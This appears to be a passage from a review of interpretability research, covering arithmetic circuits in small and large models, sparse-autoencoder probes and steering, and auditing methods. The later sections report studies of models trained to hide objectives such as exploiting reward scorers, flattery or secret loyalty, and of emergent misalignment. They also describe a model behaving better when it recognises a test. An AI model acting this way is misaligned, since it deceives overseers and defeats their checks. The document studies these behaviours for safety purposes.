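The rotation algorithm for modular addition is a good candidate for transfer to larger networks, because researchers understand it so well in small ones. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call modular arithmetic the "fruit fly" of research on how networks generalise. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Its representations of the numbers still settled into a ring, and a few frequencies came to dominate. The model did almost as well when the researchers bypassed layers 16 to 31. So a much larger network learned the same kind of representation on the same task.

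A language model learns arithmetic from text, along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized language models and found that they represent a number a as a helix. One part of the representation grows with the size of the number, and the others are its positions on circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

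On the circle with T = 10, for example, 4 and 14 are at the same point, so a number's position gives its final digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, much as the Clock algorithm combines two angles. However, the periods suit base-ten numbers rather than any particular modulus.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and found many that follow simple rules, such as becoming active when one of the numbers in a sum falls within a certain range. Each rule makes some answers more likely, and the right answer ends up the most likely because many rules support it. They conclude that a language model does sums with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising them or following one general algorithm.

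The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because both can describe the same neuron. A neuron that is active for even sums is a heuristic and also part of a circle with a period of 2. Whether the neurons amount to an algorithm depends on how well the whole set fits together.

### Six months after August

In May 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild* reported a direct test of the rotation algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents months as points around a circle, so someone who knew only the small networks would expect it to rotate August by half a turn. If it did, sums of 3 and 15 would be the same point, March, as soon as the model computed them.

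The researchers took the activations that carry the result in questions about months and copied them into ordinary addition problems. If the model had found the month by rotating around a circle of twelve, the activations from "six months after August" should have produced 2, for February. They produced 14, the sum of 6 and August's 8. Across all such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting cases where it added an unexplained 100. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 also gave different numbers, though they are the same point on a circle of twelve.

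The reverse swap also worked. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Llama therefore adds first, then converts the sum to a month. When it answered a question about months wrongly, copying its internal result into an ordinary addition question still gave the right sum 63% of the time, so the error must often have come in the conversion.

The rotation algorithm was still partly right about Llama. The sum depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. The model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%.

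| | Small network, modular addition | Llama-3.1-8B, months |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on circles | Yes | Yes |
| What the circles fit | The modulus of the task | Base-ten numbers |
| When the answer wraps around | During the addition | In a later step |

Like the small networks, Llama adds on several circles, but it uses different circles and takes the steps in a different order. The study covers only one model and only forward counting, and it doesn't explain how Llama turns a sum of 14 into February. Steering the model along these circles also required scaling them to ten times their normal size, so later layers may also use other information.

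The difference probably comes from the training data. A network trained only on addition modulo 113 gains nothing by representing numbers beyond 112, but Llama must do ordinary addition anyway and can reuse it to add months. Surprisingly, Llama does badly when asked explicitly to add modulo 7, 12 or 24. The small network's narrow task made it understandable, but also left out the ordinary addition that Llama relies on.

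### Simplified copies of the same model

Researchers can simplify the network they want to explain instead of extrapolating from a different one. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations, either by keeping only the directions of greatest variation or by replacing each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones.

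The simplified versions matched the originals closely on data like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of data, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases the original generalised and its simplified copy did not, while in others the copy did better. Either difference would mislead someone who used the copy to predict how the original would behave in new situations.

A simplified model can discard differences that matter only on new data. Suppose a model records how deeply a bracket is nested by the length of a vector, and that its training data go down to depth 10. A simplified copy that replaces each vector with the nearest of ten cluster centres, one for each depth, reproduces the model's behaviour on those data perfectly. At depth 12, the original model's vector is longer than any in training and may still work. The copy replaces it with the centre for depth 10, so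 it closes the wrong number of brackets.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple Python coding tasks, the circuits in these models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss.

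One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another registers whether they are single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. People can follow every step, but the sparse model is a different network from the ones people use. It is also less capable for its size, and Gao and colleagues could not yet scale such models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

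To connect a sparse model to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. A researcher can change an understandable part of the sparse model, such as the signal for single or double quotation marks, translate the change into the dense model and check whether the dense model's output changes as expected. Gao and colleagues describe their successes with this method so far as preliminary.

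Bridges let researchers test the comparison between exemplar and target by intervention, as causal abstraction does for algorithms. They also share causal abstraction's main difficulty, which is that a sufficiently flexible bridge could do part of the computation itself. The edits should therefore also work on tasks that were not used to train the bridges. Friedman's results are a reason for these tests to include data that differ from the training set.

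### What a transfer claim should specify

We can test whether a finding carries over only if someone states how the simplified system differs from its target, what the finding predicts about the target, and which result would count against that prediction. Olsson and colleagues did much of this. They described their evidence as weaker for models with MLP layers, suggested what else might develop in large models, and defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Without that definition, one could have called function-vector heads "fuzzy" induction heads after the fact, and Yin and Steinhardt's ablations could not have counted as evidence against the claim that the finding carries over.

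Approximate accounts also need a standard for how close the match must be. No pretrained model performs gradient descent exactly, so defenders of the gradient descent account should say how large a difference they would accept. Shen's comparison suggests that, at a minimum, the account should predict a model's output as well as the model's own output on the same examples in a different order does. For the Bayesian account, researchers could set a limit on how far a model's predictions may drift before they reject the account.

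A failed prediction is more informative when the two systems differ in only one respect. Zhang and colleagues changed the size of the network and kept the task, so they could conclude that a change in size alone need not remove the ring. Llama differs from the small networks in size, training data and the way it reads numbers, so we can't tell which difference explains its base-ten method. Training a small network on both ordinary addition and months would help to separate the effects of these differences. If that network also added in base ten and converted the sum afterwards, it would be a better simplified model of Llama than the network trained on modular addition. If it rotated around a circle of twelve, the training data alone could not explain why Llama differs from the small networks.

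## Which kind of explanation predicts and changes behaviour better?

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do in a new situation and know what to change to make it behave differently. Researchers have tested features this way more often than any other unit of explanation. The results depend heavily on what they compare the features with.

### Reading a property from the activations

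A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful, from a network's activations. An ordinary linear probe learns one weight for every number in the activation vector, whereas a sparse-autoencoder (SAE) probe uses only the strengths of a few entries in the SAE's dictionary. If those entries match concepts the network uses, the SAE probe should need fewer training examples and be less likely to pick up irrelevant details.

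Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each task, they tried several types of probe, chose the one that did best on validation data and applied it to new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them brought no average gain when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison on data with some wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than ordinary probes.

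Some dictionary entries also performed badly when the language changed. One entry detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the entry did not activate on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude responded to several languages, so not all entries have this fault.

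Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, wording tricks that get a model to comply. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on jailbreaks that differed from those in the training data. No single dictionary entry could fit the training data, and a probe that used about 20 entries fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

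Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes what such experiments show about dictionaries. He thinks a probe limited to a few entries might not generalise better even if the dictionary were perfect. In his view, the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a gap this large suggests either that the SAE failed to find the right concept or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Marks's objection is fair on the question of whether features exist, but it doesn't make the SAE probe more useful.

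Researchers can test more directly whether a dictionary is right by using artificial data, because they know its true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

A good prediction can also come without an explanation. One of Kantamneni's tasks was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's. A single dictionary entry scored 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so the entry predicted the labels fairly well without explaining how machine writing differs from human writing. The researchers noticed this flaw in their data because the entry was readable, although they later found that an ordinary probe would have exposed it too. Smith and colleagues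 also found SAEs useful for spotting such flaws.

### Steering towards a concept

A researcher steers a model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of doing this in two Gemma models, with 500 concepts at each of four places in the networks. A language model rated every response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

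3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which punishes a low rating more than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three gives 0 overall. A model that inserts the concept everywhere but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept, on the same scale as Kantamneni's probes.

| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
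|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it. This can happen even in a network with two neurons. Suppose a concept adds c to the first neuron and an unrelated property adds n to both, so that they hold c + n and n. A probe can recover c exactly by subtracting the second neuron from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept itself moves the activation along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction therefore also lowers the second neuron, which may affect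 later layers as if the unrelated property had changed.

Similarly, using labelled examples to choose the SAE entries that best detect a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) attributes SAEs' weak steering results to how researchers choose the entries. Most entries either respond to a concept in the input or push the output towards one, and only a few do both. Selecting entries by their effect on the output nearly tripled SAEs' score on AxBench. At one of the two layers tested, SAEs then steered better than any other method that works on activations, and at the other they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

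Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead improved the labels by matching dictionary entries to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the matched entries worked about as well as LoRA, and skipping any check of how the entries affected the output made only a modest difference. This is good evidence that some features cause what their labels describe. But the method starts from the dictionary and picks the tags that fit it best, so it does not show that a user who wants a particular concept will find an entry for it.

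Prompting still did better than feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see it as more useful for checking an explanation than for running a product.

### Predicting what an edit will do

When a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the two parameters a and b. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

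Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that finds and investigates thousands of such cases, mostly in real conversations. They gave a second language model, the predictor, a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted a change as real if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as absent if its rate moved by at most 15 points. Renaming the parameters moved the rate by 83 points, well above the threshold for a real change.

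Some predictors could also consult a tool that reads the target model's activations. One tool listed active SAE features, and two others described the activations in words. None of the tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone for either of the two main target models, and this held for predictors from three different companies.

The tools' output usually included both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, the output of one tool described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A list of active features doesn't show which of them matter, so the predictor has to guess, and could make much the same guesses from the transcript alone.

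This result does not count against circuit tracing, because it concerns features as descriptions of what is active, and the case for features and circuits has always relied on interventions as well. The researchers excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene on the model would be close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

### Searching for a hidden objective

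In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret flaw and challenge others to find it. In a well-known 2025 game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three teams of investigators had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. A fourth team could only converse with the model and did not identify it. SAE features helped some investigators, but Marks has since acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative.

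Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the game in *AuditBench*. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to discourage confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt.

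With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied texts, which the target continued outside its usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that read or altered the activations helped most on models that were trained on descriptive documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

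Part of the problem was the investigator. Some tools produced good evidence when tested separately, but the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same features.

The planted flaws also make these games easier than a real audit. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the same types of tool on behaviours that nobody had planted, and suggest that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces.

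### The assistant as a character

The most influential account of assistants as whole systems treats them as actors. A language model learns to imitate many types of author and character while learning to predict text. Later training selects one of these, the helpful assistant, and strengthens it. One can then predict the model's responses by considering what that character would do. This is an idealisation because it treats every answer as the work of a single character with stable traits.

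An experiment in early 2025 made the character account more popular. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a result called emergent misalignment. The character account explains this fairly naturally, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. But people who already thought of assistants as characters had not publicly predicted the result.

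*Persona features control emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studied the effect by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare the features active in GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. In ordinary text, the feature most closely tied to the change was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. This is one of the best results for SAEs because the researchers did not have to specify the concept beforehand, and the feature they found controlled the behaviour as well as accompanying it.

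Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from the other end. The researcher names a trait, such as sycophancy, and proceeds as follows:

1. Prompt the model to show the trait, then prompt it to avoid the trait.
2. Average the activations over each set of responses.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, v.

The direction can then help to assess training data before anyone uses it. For each prompt in the data, the researcher compares the response that the data would teach with the one the model would give anyway:

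shift = average of (taught response · v) − average of (model's own response · v).

If the responses in the training data average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own responses average 1.2 (invented figures), the shift is 1.8. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data with larger shifts generally changed the trait more. Researchers can calculate the shift before training begins, so they can use it to predict the change.

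Both strategies contributed to these results. The researchers used the idea that traits belong to a character to decide what to look for, but a persona vector is a direction in activations, calculated in the same way as the difference between averages in AxBench. The OpenAI feature is also a direction, and its label comes from the character account.

In 2026, *The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu and colleagues, extended this account by mapping the activations for several hundred characters. It found that the main direction of variation separates the usual assistant from other roles. Models drifted away from the assistant's end in some long conversations, such as emotional ones, and limiting this drift reduced harmful answers. Anthropic set out the general theory the same year in *The persona selection model*, though much of the evidence it discusses was already known. Betley's team, for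 example, had found that training on insecure code did not make a model malicious if the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This fits the theory well, since an honest character would agree to such a request.

However, there are so many characters to choose from that someone could find one to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The account's predictions can be proved wrong only if its defenders say beforehand which character a set of training data suggests and which untested behaviours should follow from it.

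### Starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for starting with large-scale patterns in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare language models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which people don't predict by following individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress the workings of such a large network into an explanation that people can understand, and point to years of disappointing results from attempts to explain networks by their smallest parts. They would rather study representations spread across many neurons and use them to monitor and control a model.

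The approach they recommend also finds directions in activations and intervenes on them, so their disagreement with research on features is mostly about where to start and how complete an explanation must be. Marks partly agrees with them about completeness. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations are worth much more than approximate ones, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. Their argument is stronger against the hope of listing everything a network computes than against tracing one circuit to answer one question.

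In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) want researchers to make more use of experiments that don't involve looking inside the model. They point out that prompting led to the discovery of in-context learning and of the benefits of step-by-step reasoning, while research on internals has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. Careful prompting can also expose surprising limits. For example, GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet but had trouble encoding text with it. Holtzman and Tan consider the two approaches complementary.

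Renaming the parameters in Karvonen's example was an experiment of the kind they recommend, and it clearly explained the mistake without access to activations. It didn't show how the names influenced the computation, but a programmer who wants to avoid the error may not need to know.

### Usefulness as the test

Nobody can check a dictionary against a language model's true features, so Smith and colleagues favour judging methods by what they achieve. They argue that if SAEs are eventually going to help with difficult problems, they should already make something possible that simpler methods do not. After their results on harmful requests, and similar results from other groups, the Google DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to help with puzzling failures that nobody knows how to describe in advance.

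The team generalised this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which recommends picking a measurable task connected to a safety goal and trying the simplest methods first. In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach separately from the "ambitious" one, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

Marks sees two possible conclusions from a result that favours a simple baseline. The task may have been easier than it looked, so success on it was never strong evidence for SAEs. Or there may be fewer problems that require interpretability of any kind. He counts a linear probe as an interpretability method only if researchers use the direction it finds, and otherwise as an ordinary classifier. Another participant in the same discussion thought that studying inputs and outputs is often enough today but may not be enough for future models.

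Such methods already struggle with a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an attempt to measure this effect from inside the model. Researchers identified directions and SAE features connected with the idea that a situation was artificial, then suppressed them during safety tests. The model behaved worse in some tests, and Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part, but not all, of its good behaviour. Conversation alone could not have shown this so directly. But the conclusion depends on whether the features were labelled correctly. If they also represent suspicion or caution in general, suppressing them might make the model behave worse even in situations it took to be real.
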